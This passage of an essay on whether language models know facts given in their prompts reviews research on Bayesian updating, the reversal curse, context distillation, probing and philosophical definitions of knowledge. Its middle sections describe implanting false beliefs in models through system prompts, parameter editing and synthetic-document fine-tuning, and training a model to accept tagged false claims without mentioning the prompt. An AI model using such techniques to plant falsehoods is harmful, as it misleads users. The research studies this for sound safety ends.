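This reply is good for coin tosses but weaker for other tasks. When the seven-billion-parameter model had the harder task of predicting a number from two others, its loss was still 0.318 bits per prediction after 100 examples.

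Genewein and colleagues expect models to approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) supports this, reporting that larger and more capable models from five families updated their probabilities more coherently. Falck and colleagues found the opposite on coin tosses, where GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the largest GPT-3. The two results may be compatible, because the 2025 study covered only models that had been pre-trained and not trained further, whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been instruction-tuned. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain the poor results they found.

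Incoherence is a problem for the claim that prompting is Bayesian inference, but it doesn't distinguish prompted information from trained information, because beliefs from training are incoherent too. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same common-sense question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible. The prompt contained no helpful facts, so the model's opinion had to come from its parameters. Its average probabilities still drifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues read the later stability as a sign that the model can reach a coherent state, though they note that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

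*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same idea to beliefs that a model reasons about at length. It measures whether the model's first opinion alone predicts which way that opinion will move. If the model's probability usually rises when it starts at 0.7 and falls when it starts at 0.3, the model is entrenching its first opinion and giving too little weight to the evidence. People also do this, and we usually still say they have knowledge.

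### Reading a fact backwards

Berglund and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't infer "B is A". This is known as the reversal curse. A person who learns that Daphne Barrington, a fictional celebrity in their dataset, directed "A Journey Through Time" can also say who directed the film, but a fine-tuned model often can't.

Chan and colleagues reported in 2022 that transformers generalise differently from information in their context than from information in their weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same data either in a prompt or through fine-tuning. They scored the model on how probable it found the right answer compared with several wrong ones. It was nearly perfect on reversals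 (inferring "B is A" from "A is B") when the whole celebrity dataset was in its prompt, but scored close to zero after fine-tuning.

A score near zero is worse than guessing, since each question had four options. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had appeared at the end of a sentence in training, and the right name had only appeared at the beginning. This bias would hide any weak knowledge of the reversed fact, so the score understates what the model had learned.

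The difference between fine-tuning and prompting probably comes from how each stores a sentence. Fine-tuning on "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time" trains the model to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film. In a prompt, the title comes after the name, so attention can carry the name into the activations at the title. When a later question mentions the film, attention can match it to the title and retrieve the name.

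Lampinen and colleagues also tested other kinds of inference, using nonsense words so that the model couldn't have learned the answers in earlier training. In one test, the model was given statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to say how glon compare with femp. It again did better with the statements in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, but by a smaller margin. Another test used pairs such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. The model did somewhat better than chance on these after fine-tuning, and much better with the statements in its prompt.

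Their largest test was an invented encyclopedia of 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with the structure of real knowledge but with nonsense nouns, verbs and adjectives. The results were less one-sided:

- On reversals and syllogisms, the prompt did substantially better than fine-tuning, although fine-tuning alone now beat chance on reversals. Other facts in the encyclopedia may have provided another route to the answer.
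- On rephrased versions of facts stated in the articles, the prompt was somewhat better.
- On categories about which the articles gave a single fact, namely what larger category they belonged to, the prompt brought almost no improvement, and both methods did badly.

The model did worse as its context grew, so for the largest datasets the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, relying on the overlap among many of them.

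Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by adding inferences to the training data. They had a model read the original data in its prompt and write out what followed from it, such as reversals and links between documents. The model fine-tuned on the expanded data did about as well as the prompted one on the celebrities, and better in many of the encyclopedia tests.

These results come from one main model and fairly short fine-tuning runs. Pre-training may leave more flexible knowledge than fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences, because it presents a well-known fact in many wordings and in both directions. Still, rigid use isn't a good reason to deny that prompted information is knowledge. In these tests, rigidity mostly affected information stored in the parameters, and reasoning over a prompt overcame it.

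### Beliefs under pressure

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead ask how deeply a model holds a belief once it has one. They count a belief as deep if the model applies it to related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

They tried three ways of making Meta's Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, mostly one at a time. The first was a system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the conversation. Another model wrote 20 persuasive versions of the prompt for each claim, and they used the best. The second was direct editing, which changes selected parameters to replace one stored association with another. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a model writes tens of thousands of varied texts, such as articles and textbook passages, that take the claim for granted, and the target model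 trains on them along with ordinary web pages.

One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test how widely the model applied this claim, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Prompted and fine-tuned models both used the false temperature in tasks like these. Direct editing usually failed, often implanting one consequence of the claim without the others.

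The difference between the fine-tuned and prompted models appeared when they were challenged. In one test, the models were told that they had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their false beliefs and sometimes tried to convince the other model, while the prompted models often gave up theirs.

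Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't implant beliefs deeply. That seems right for the claims they tested, but it is weak evidence about whether prompted information can be knowledge, because every claim was false and most contradicted what the model had learned. A prompted model still has its original belief in its parameters, so it can return to the correct answer, 350°F, when asked to reconsider. The fine-tuned model held the false belief more deeply and was further from knowledge. A fairer test of knowledge would put a true, surprising and well-supported claim in the prompt, then check whether the model keeps it when given bad arguments against it but gives it up when given good ones.

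Training a claim into a model's parameters also does not guarantee that the model will believe it deeply. A model fine-tuned to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The evidence from models' activations is also mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones on general knowledge. It classified most of the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, whether the claims were implanted by prompting or by fine-tuning. They then trained a stricter probe on a smaller model to look for any single direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. This probe distinguished the prompted claims and most of the fine-tuned ones from truths,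 missing only some of the most plausible. But they point out that this doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves those claims. When they examined one of these probes, it seemed to respond partly to how normal or surprising a text was.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

If prompted beliefs are shallow, the cause could lie in prompts themselves or in how developers train models to read them. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) provide evidence for the second explanation in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt, so that researchers wouldn't have to fine-tune a new model for each false belief they study.

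Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false claims, such as one that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared. Each document followed a prompt that stated the document's claim inside a tag. The researchers then tested the model on claims it had not seen in training. In one test, the tag stated that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and they asked the model roughly how high above sea level Canada's capital is.

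A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9 per cent of the time. After training on 100 claims, it succeeded on new claims 65 per cent of the time, and after 10,000, 86 per cent. On some questions that required inference, the trained model did almost as well as models fine-tuned on the particular claim, but it was easier than they were to persuade out of its belief. It also did less well on claims about events after its training ended, which it tended to attribute to the prompt.

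Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of private disbelief, using a method that translates activations in the middle layers into the words they would make more likely. When the original model processed a false claim from the tag, these included words such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained model, such words showed up about as little for false claims as for true ones.

The new claims weren't in the parameters, and training hadn't made the model any more likely to assert them when the tag was removed. So the content of the belief came from the prompt, while training determined how firmly the model held it. Neither view, in its simple form, easily explains this. The result suggests that training can change the shallowness Slocum and colleagues measured, at least in a small model and on claims written by the same generator as the training claims. Models fine-tuned on a single false claim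 also became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, but the model that read its claims from the tag mostly did not.

They then used reinforcement learning to penalise any mention of the tag in the answer or the reasoning before it. The success rate rose again, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt, because they had trained it on the same behaviour they were measuring.

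Their measure also counts citing a source as a failure. This suits their purpose, since a model that says "according to the facts provided" may be accepting the facts only for the sake of the prompt, but it makes less sense as a test of knowledge. Someone who says that, according to the harbour office, Oswin Tarrel is the harbour master knows this as well as someone who has forgotten where she heard it, and the person who remembers the source can more easily correct the belief if the office turns out to be unreliable. Models usually can't say which training document a fact came from, but they often can identify the source when the document is in the prompt. In this respect, a belief from the prompt is better grounded than one in the parameters.

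### When the conversation ends

Prompted information does worst on persistence, since a new conversation starts without it. It can also disappear during a conversation. When the text outgrows the model's context window, the software has to cut the oldest part or replace it with a summary, and the model loses any details, such as a name, that the summary leaves out.

Commercial chatbots that seem to remember their users generally get around this in the same way as the harness that kept the harbour master's name in a file. A program saves notes and puts some or all of them into later prompts. The notes are still prompted information, with the same strengths and weaknesses. The model can probably reason backwards from them easily but may abandon them under pressure, and reading a note many times doesn't make the model hold it more firmly. Much also depends on what the program saves. If it records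 the name but not that the appointment was temporary, every later conversation starts with a misleading note.

Context distillation moves the information into the parameters. It uses two copies of a model. The teacher has the prompt and the student doesn't, and training adjusts the student's parameters until its answers match the teacher's. In the notation used earlier, with P for the prompt, x for a question, θ for the original parameters and θ′ for the student's, training minimises

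Σ p(y | P, x; θ) log [ p(y | P, x; θ) / p(y | x; θ′) ]

added up over the possible answers y and averaged over many questions. The quantity is zero only when the two copies give every answer the same probability. Suppose the teacher gives "Oswin Tarrel" a probability of 0.9 and all other answers together 0.1, while the student is at 0.5 and 0.5. The sum is then 0.53 bits, with logarithms to base 2, and it falls to zero as the student approaches 0.9. From then on, the student can produce the name with no prompt about Quellmouth at all.

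The student learns only what the chosen questions elicit from the teacher. Mazzawi and colleagues calculated a parameter change to replace a prompt, and accuracy dropped when they reworded the questions. The reversal curse suggests that a student trained only on "Who is the harbour master?" may also be unable to say what job Oswin Tarrel has, although the teacher could. Lampinen and colleagues filled gaps of this kind by adding inferences to their training data. Synthetic document fine-tuning does something similar on a larger scale by turning a description of a world in which the claim is true into thousands of documents.

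It is odd to start calling information knowledge only once it moves from the prompt into a model's parameters, since the student can often do less with it than the teacher could. The same was true of the invented dictionaries that Mazzawi and colleagues moved into a model's parameters. The information lasts longer there, and the model is somewhat harder to argue out of it, but neither is always an advantage. If Quellmouth appoints a new harbour master, someone can correct the saved note by changing one line, whereas the student needs further training and may still sometimes answer "Oswin Tarrel".

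## What would it take for a model to know what its prompt says?

Anyone who says that a model knows a fact only once the fact has moved from the prompt into the parameters needs a definition of knowledge that explains why the move matters. Machine-learning researchers have mostly used a definition that can't explain this, because it applies regardless of where an answer comes from.

### Completing the sentence

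Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, said that a model knows a fact if it can fill in the missing word of a sentence that states it. By this definition, a model that completes "Dante was born in ____" with "Florence" knows where Dante was born. They built a test called LAMA by turning facts from several databases into such sentences, and tried it on models including BERT, which Google had trained to fill in hidden words. Each model had to rank the right word above about 21,000 others. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) use almost the same definition in their survey, *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, where a model has mastered a piece of knowledge if it answers the corresponding question correctly.

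Suppose a prompt says that the harbour master of Quellmouth is Oswin Tarrel, then continues "The harbour master of Quellmouth is ____". By this standard, a model that repeats the name knows the fact, and so does a ten-line program that searches the text for the same words and prints what follows them. Petroni and colleagues had little reason to exclude such cases, because they were testing what BERT had stored in training and gave it only the incomplete sentence.

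The problem arises when researchers add other text to the prompt. *How to Query Language Models?* reports that in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020), relevant passages significantly raised BERT's LAMA scores without any further training. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) examined where such gains come from. Added passages raised accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent, but they helped mainly when they contained the answer, and accuracy fell slightly when they didn't. When the researchers blanked out the answer in the passages, accuracy was still 36 per cent. Part of the remaining gain may have come from inference, because passages helped much more when the model could reconstruct the blanked-out word from the surrounding text.

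### Five definitions from philosophy

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into criteria that researchers could try to test on a language model. They illustrated several by asking Llama-3-8B about the claim that platypuses are mammals.

Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief, but he thinks no one can hold a belief in isolation. The version of this definition for language models requires the model to be more confident in the claim than in its alternatives, believe everything that follows from it, and believe nothing that contradicts it. Llama-3 failed because its output included the claims that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Many people would fail in the same way, and probably no one has ever fully passed, since every claim has endless consequences.

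Fierro and colleagues take a more familiar definition, justified true belief, from Robert Nozick. The model must be confident in a true claim and have a justification for it, which could be a training document that clearly states the claim or a sound chain of reasoning. Llama-3 passed this test by listing the features that make an animal a mammal and explaining that platypuses have them despite laying eggs. Fierro and colleagues also mention that a model could justify a claim by citing a source, which is easier when the fact is in its prompt.

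Timothy Williamson argues that knowledge can't be broken down into belief plus other ingredients. Fierro and colleagues adapt this to language models by saying that a model knows a claim if the claim is in its "knowledge bank", but they note that nobody has yet identified such a component. On the most extreme reading, the whole model is the bank, so it knows whatever it outputs. They advise against using this definition. It is also a loose translation of Williamson, whom philosophers usually read as saying that people can know only what is true.

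Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that arises from intellectual virtue, which means that the believer reaches the truth because they were aiming at it. The version for models requires that the cause of the belief be "motivated only by truthfulness". Fierro and colleagues say that how to test this is an open question, but they suggest that when a model takes a claim from reliable text in its prompt, researchers should examine its internal workings to show that it used that text. This would rule out a lucky guess. It would be much weaker evidence that the model was motivated only by truthfulness, since developers also train chatbots to follow instructions and please their users.

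The last definition comes from J. L. Austin, who held that knowing something means being able to make correct and relevant assertions about it. A model passes if it probably believes the claim and probably gets the relevant consequences right. Llama-3 passed because its belief that mammals don't lay eggs is right about nearly all mammals. Researchers who edit facts in a model's parameters already use a similar test. After changing a footballer's team, they check whether the model's answers about his league and country of residence change too. They could run the same test on a team named in a prompt.

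### What philosophers and computer scientists say

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom 50.4 per cent called themselves philosophers and 36.2 per cent computer scientists. Respondents read a story in which scientists establish that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated informal statements of the five definitions from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, ratings of 1 and 2 count as disagreement, and 4 and 5 as agreement.

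| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

When asked whether large language models have knowledge now, 11 per cent of the philosophers said yes and 54 per cent said no. Among the computer scientists, 34 per cent said yes and 31 per cent said no. More people in both groups, 24 per cent of philosophers and 55 per cent of computer scientists, accepted that such models could have knowledge in theory. Only 22 per cent of philosophers and 7 per cent of computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, though some respondents may have been thinking of animals.

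Only about 53 philosophers took part, so 11 per cent is six people, and Fierro and colleagues recruited respondents through mailing lists and personal contacts. The survey's statement of the true-belief definition left out its requirement about consequences, and the word "useful" in the statement about predictions may have put people off. The questions also referred to "large language models" without distinguishing a trained model from a running one, so we can't infer whether respondents would credit a model with knowledge of its prompt. But a sentence-completion test doesn't measure knowledge under either of the two definitions most popular with respondents, justification and virtue.

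One reason to deny that language models know anything is that they have no beliefs. *The Polite Liar* (2025) takes this position, on the grounds that models lack intentional states and awareness of what they represent, but argues that we can still assess their outputs as knowledge claims. A model that tells a customer "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to any tracking data has made an unjustified claim. With the tracking record in its prompt, the same claim would presumably be justified. So even someone who denies that models know anything can accept that a prompt changes which of their claims are justified.

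Others are willing to attribute beliefs to models that meet certain conditions. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, an internal state that counts as a belief should usually be right, fit with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. A single statement by the model isn't enough. None of these conditions requires the state to be in the parameters, so activations produced by a prompt could meet them. Experiments testing whether they do have had mixed results so far. Prompted models applied false claims widely but often gave them up when challenged.

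### Learning from what someone says

People learn most of what they know from other people. Hardly anyone has independent evidence of their own date of birth, for example. Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony, and Austin thought trusting it was an essential part of communicating. If a passage in a prompt counts as testimony, a model could learn the harbour master's name from it much as a visitor would by asking at the harbour office.

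Whether the model meets a condition Nozick proposed for knowledge depends on who wrote the prompt. Roughly, a person doesn't know something if she would still have believed it had it been false. This seems to support the obvious objection that the model doesn't know the name because it would have repeated any other just as readily. But suppose a program copies the passage from a page that the harbour office keeps up to date on its website. If someone else had got the job, the page would have named that person, and so would the model. The model meets the condition because it repeats what the page says. If the passage came from a prankster who always writes "Oswin Tarrel", the model would fail the condition, even if the name happened to be right.

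A photocopier loaded with the same page would pass too, so learning from testimony must involve more than this. Philosophers disagree about what else the listener must contribute. Some say she may accept what she is told unless she has a reason to doubt it, and others say she needs a positive reason to trust the speaker. Young children make the stricter view harder to defend. A four-year-old can know her address because her father told her, even though she has never checked his reliability and would have believed a wrong address too.

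Even on the lenient view, a listener must respond to reasons for doubt. Models do this to some extent, since they followed documents less often when a drug dose was far from the one they would have given. But they had something from training to compare the dose with. No model has anything to compare with the name of Quellmouth's harbour master, so it would have to judge the source. One could test this by putting the same sentence naming Oswin Tarrel as harbour master in a council notice, a chapter of a novel, and a message introduced as entirely made up. If the model is equally confident in all three cases that Tarrel really holds the post, it falls short of the lenient standard.

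A model's ability to reject false claims matters more when its sources are less reliable. Suppose a model repeats 95 per cent of the true claims in its prompts and 40 per cent of the false ones. If half the claims it reads are false, about 70 per cent of the claims it repeats will be true, compared with 50 per cent for a model that repeats everything. If only one claim in twenty is false, the figures are about 98 and 95 per cent. A model that repeats everything would therefore be almost as reliable as the selective one when using a carefully curated collection, but much less reliable on the open internet.

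A listener also has to keep what a speaker believes separate from what is true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Suzgun and colleagues that models often fail to acknowledge a user's stated belief when it is false. If a user says he believes that Osaka is the capital of Japan and then asks what he believes, such a model may tell him that the capital is Tokyo instead of answering. It has then lost track of who said what, which it would need to know to weigh one source against another.

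The prompts in Cases C and D make their own claims true, so they aren't testimony and the writer's reliability hardly matters. Someone who invents a game can't be mistaken about its rules, and someone who decides to label praise "vark" can't be mistaken about that label.

### Knowing that and knowing how

All five definitions concern knowing that something is true. Fierro and colleagues set aside knowing how to do something, which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle discussed in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A language model can have one kind of knowledge without the other. GPT-5.1 could list most of the requirements in a CL-bench document when asked, yet often broke them in its answers. In Case D, a model might recite the rules of the invented game perfectly and then make an illegal move.

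A prompt can't supply all the know-how a model needs. It can describe a procedure, but following a description takes skill, and so would following a description of how to follow descriptions. Some skill therefore has to be in the parameters before any prompt can help. The steering view is right about this, though a person also needs some skill before a manual can help.

A prompt may still supply know-how. A good cook who has never made bouillabaisse can make it once she has a recipe, and some people would say she now knows how. Others would say so only once she can make it without looking at the recipe. They disagree about how long the ability must last and where the instructions must be, and much of the disagreement about prompts is over the same two things. Someone could reasonably hold the supply view about facts and the steering view about skills. Experiments on facts would then mostly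 support the supply view, while failures such as the one to sort in descending order would support the steering view.

### When the test supplies the answer

A definition of knowledge is of little use if the test supplies the knowledge it is supposed to detect. Petroni and colleagues described their scores as a lower bound on what BERT knew, because a different wording might have brought out more facts. Other researchers then found wordings that raised the scores, which seemed to show that BERT had known more all along.

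In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) raised the scores further but questioned that conclusion. For each relation, such as place of birth, they used gradient descent to find a soft prompt that helped BERT answer correctly on up to 1,000 training facts. They then tested the prompt on different facts. This seems to prevent the prompt from supplying the answers, because learning that Dante was born in Florence doesn't tell you where John Donne was born.

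But the facts had patterns. The answer was Antarctica for 72 per cent of the continent items and French for 60 per cent of the native-language items. Names revealed other answers, such as the maker of the Chevrolet Impala. A simple statistical classifier fitted only to the training facts, without a language model, got 24.6 per cent of the test right.

To find out whether prompts exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues optimised soft prompts for a network with BERT's design but random parameters. The network had not been trained on any text, so its parameters held no facts. With the optimised prompts, it still answered about 20 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with about 51 per cent for the real BERT. It got 72 per cent of the questions about continents right by answering "Antarctica". The content of those answers came entirely from the optimised prompts.

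They then separated the facts that models fitted to the training data could predict from the facts that those models could not. The table gives the real BERT's percentage of correct answers.

| How researchers chose the prompt | All facts | Predictable facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it by hand | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Selected among paraphrases | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| Searched for ordinary tokens | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
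| Optimised a soft prompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

Searching for tokens added 27 points on the predictable facts but only about two on the other facts, so most of that apparent knowledge probably came from the search. The soft prompts added nearly nine points on the other facts, which is better evidence that they brought out something BERT had stored. Zhong and colleagues warn that some of those other facts might be predictable in ways they didn't test.

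Small changes to an ordinary prompt can have the same effect. BERT completed "has the position of" with "bishop" 9.5 per cent of the time. Adding "a" to the end of the prompt raised this to 50.9 per cent, although only 27.3 per cent of the people in the test were bishops. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, still says it is unclear whether optimised prompts do better because they leak new knowledge into the model.

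These results qualify the earlier argument that keeping the prompt fixed while varying the question shows whether an answer comes from the parameters. A fixed prompt can still supply the same answer to every question, and if that answer is right 72 per cent of the time, the model will look knowledgeable. Case A doesn't have this problem, because always giving the most common answer for the relations between places and their capitals was right only 0.2 per cent of the time. The word "Capital:" therefore can't have supplied the correct answers.

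A prompt can also keep a model from giving an answer it has learned. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) took sentences that BERT had completed correctly and put a wrong word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ____". If BERT then answers "talk", it would be wrong to conclude that its parameters no longer hold the fact that birds fly. The opposite error is to credit a document in the prompt with an answer that came from the model's parameters. *LastingBench* (2025) checks for this by removing the document, as Dou and colleagues did with CL-bench.

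### Facts that a model holds but doesn't state

If a prompt can hide knowledge, a wrong answer is weak evidence of ignorance. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much three models of seven to nine billion parameters hold in this way. They define knowledge by ranking. For each question, they collect right and wrong answers, pair every right answer with every wrong one, and count how often some method of scoring puts the right answer higher:

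K = (pairs with the right answer scored higher) / (all pairs)

The score can be external, computed from the model's output probabilities, or internal, computed from its activations. The internal score comes from a probe trained to judge whether an answer is correct. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher K than any external score.

In one example, the question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of them, so K was 0.375. The probe ranked the right answer higher in all eight, so K was 1, which counts as perfect knowledge.

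Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe's K was on average 40 per cent higher than the best outside method's. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues also had each model answer every question 1,000 times. For 9 per cent of the questions, the model never produced a right answer, but when the researchers added one to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer.

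"Perfect knowledge" is too strong a term for this. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, which was enough because the wrong answers scored lower. The probe also learned from about 2,000 other questions on the same four relations, so, as with the optimised prompts, some of the knowledge may lie in the probe and not the model. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing relations whose answers are hard to guess and by keeping test facts out of the probe's training data. A deeper doubt is whether the model uses the fact, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. If a fact never affects the model's output, it is hard to see why we should call it the model's belief and not just information that a researcher can extract.

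Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compare a model's answers to different prompts rather than using probes, so they could include models whose activations are not public. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually gives the right answer to at least one of two prompts that begin with the article text that precedes the fact. They count it as known if the model usually answers all four of their ordinary questions about it correctly, two in each direction. For example, the model should be able to answer both where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

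GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer immediately. When models built to reason could do so before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. The opening text averages 116 words and never contains the answer, but it may sometimes help a model guess it. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

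This is strong evidence for the steering view about encyclopaedic facts. When a few sentences of background enable a leading model to answer a question about something in Wikipedia, they most likely helped it find a fact it had already stored. This also adds to the doubt about whether the facts Xu and colleagues put into prompts were new to their models. None of this applies to a name drawn from a hat after training ended, because the model has no stored fact to find.

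But this definition of knowing can also be applied to facts in a prompt. A model with the harbour master's name in its prompt can be tested on all four kinds of question, and the work on reversals suggests that it would do well in both directions. If it passed, it would know who the harbour master is by a standard that GPT-5 fails for at least a quarter of the facts in Calderon and colleagues' selection from Wikipedia.

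### The five cases

Applying the definitions to the five cases requires some assumptions. The trained model gets credit for a claim if it would pass the test on prompts that don't supply that claim. In Case B, Quellmouth must be a real town and the passage must be an accurate notice from its harbour office, because most of these definitions don't allow anyone to know a falsehood. In Case C, the claim is that "vark" is the label for praise, and in Case D, it is that the game has the rules described. In Case E, the claim is that Osaka is the capital of Japan, and the model gives that answer.

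Each cell gives the verdict for the trained model first and for a capable running model second. "Open" means current tests don't settle the question. Justification is open in Case A because a model usually can't identify where it learned that Tokyo is the capital, but it can cite the prompt in Cases B to D. Prediction is open in Case D because models on CL-bench often missed what followed from the rules they had read. The row for Williamson uses the extreme reading, on which a model knows whatever it says.

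| Definition | A: Tokyo | B: harbour master | C: nonsense labels | D: invented game | E: Osaka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct completion (Petroni and colleagues) | yes / yes | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes | no / no |
| True belief with all its consequences (Sartwell) | open / open | no / open | no / open | no / open | no / no |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | open / open | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes | no / no |
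| Whatever the model says (Williamson, extreme reading) | yes / yes | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | open / open | no / open | no / open | no / open | no / no |
| Correct and relevant predictions (Austin) | yes / yes | no / yes | no / yes | no / open | no / no |
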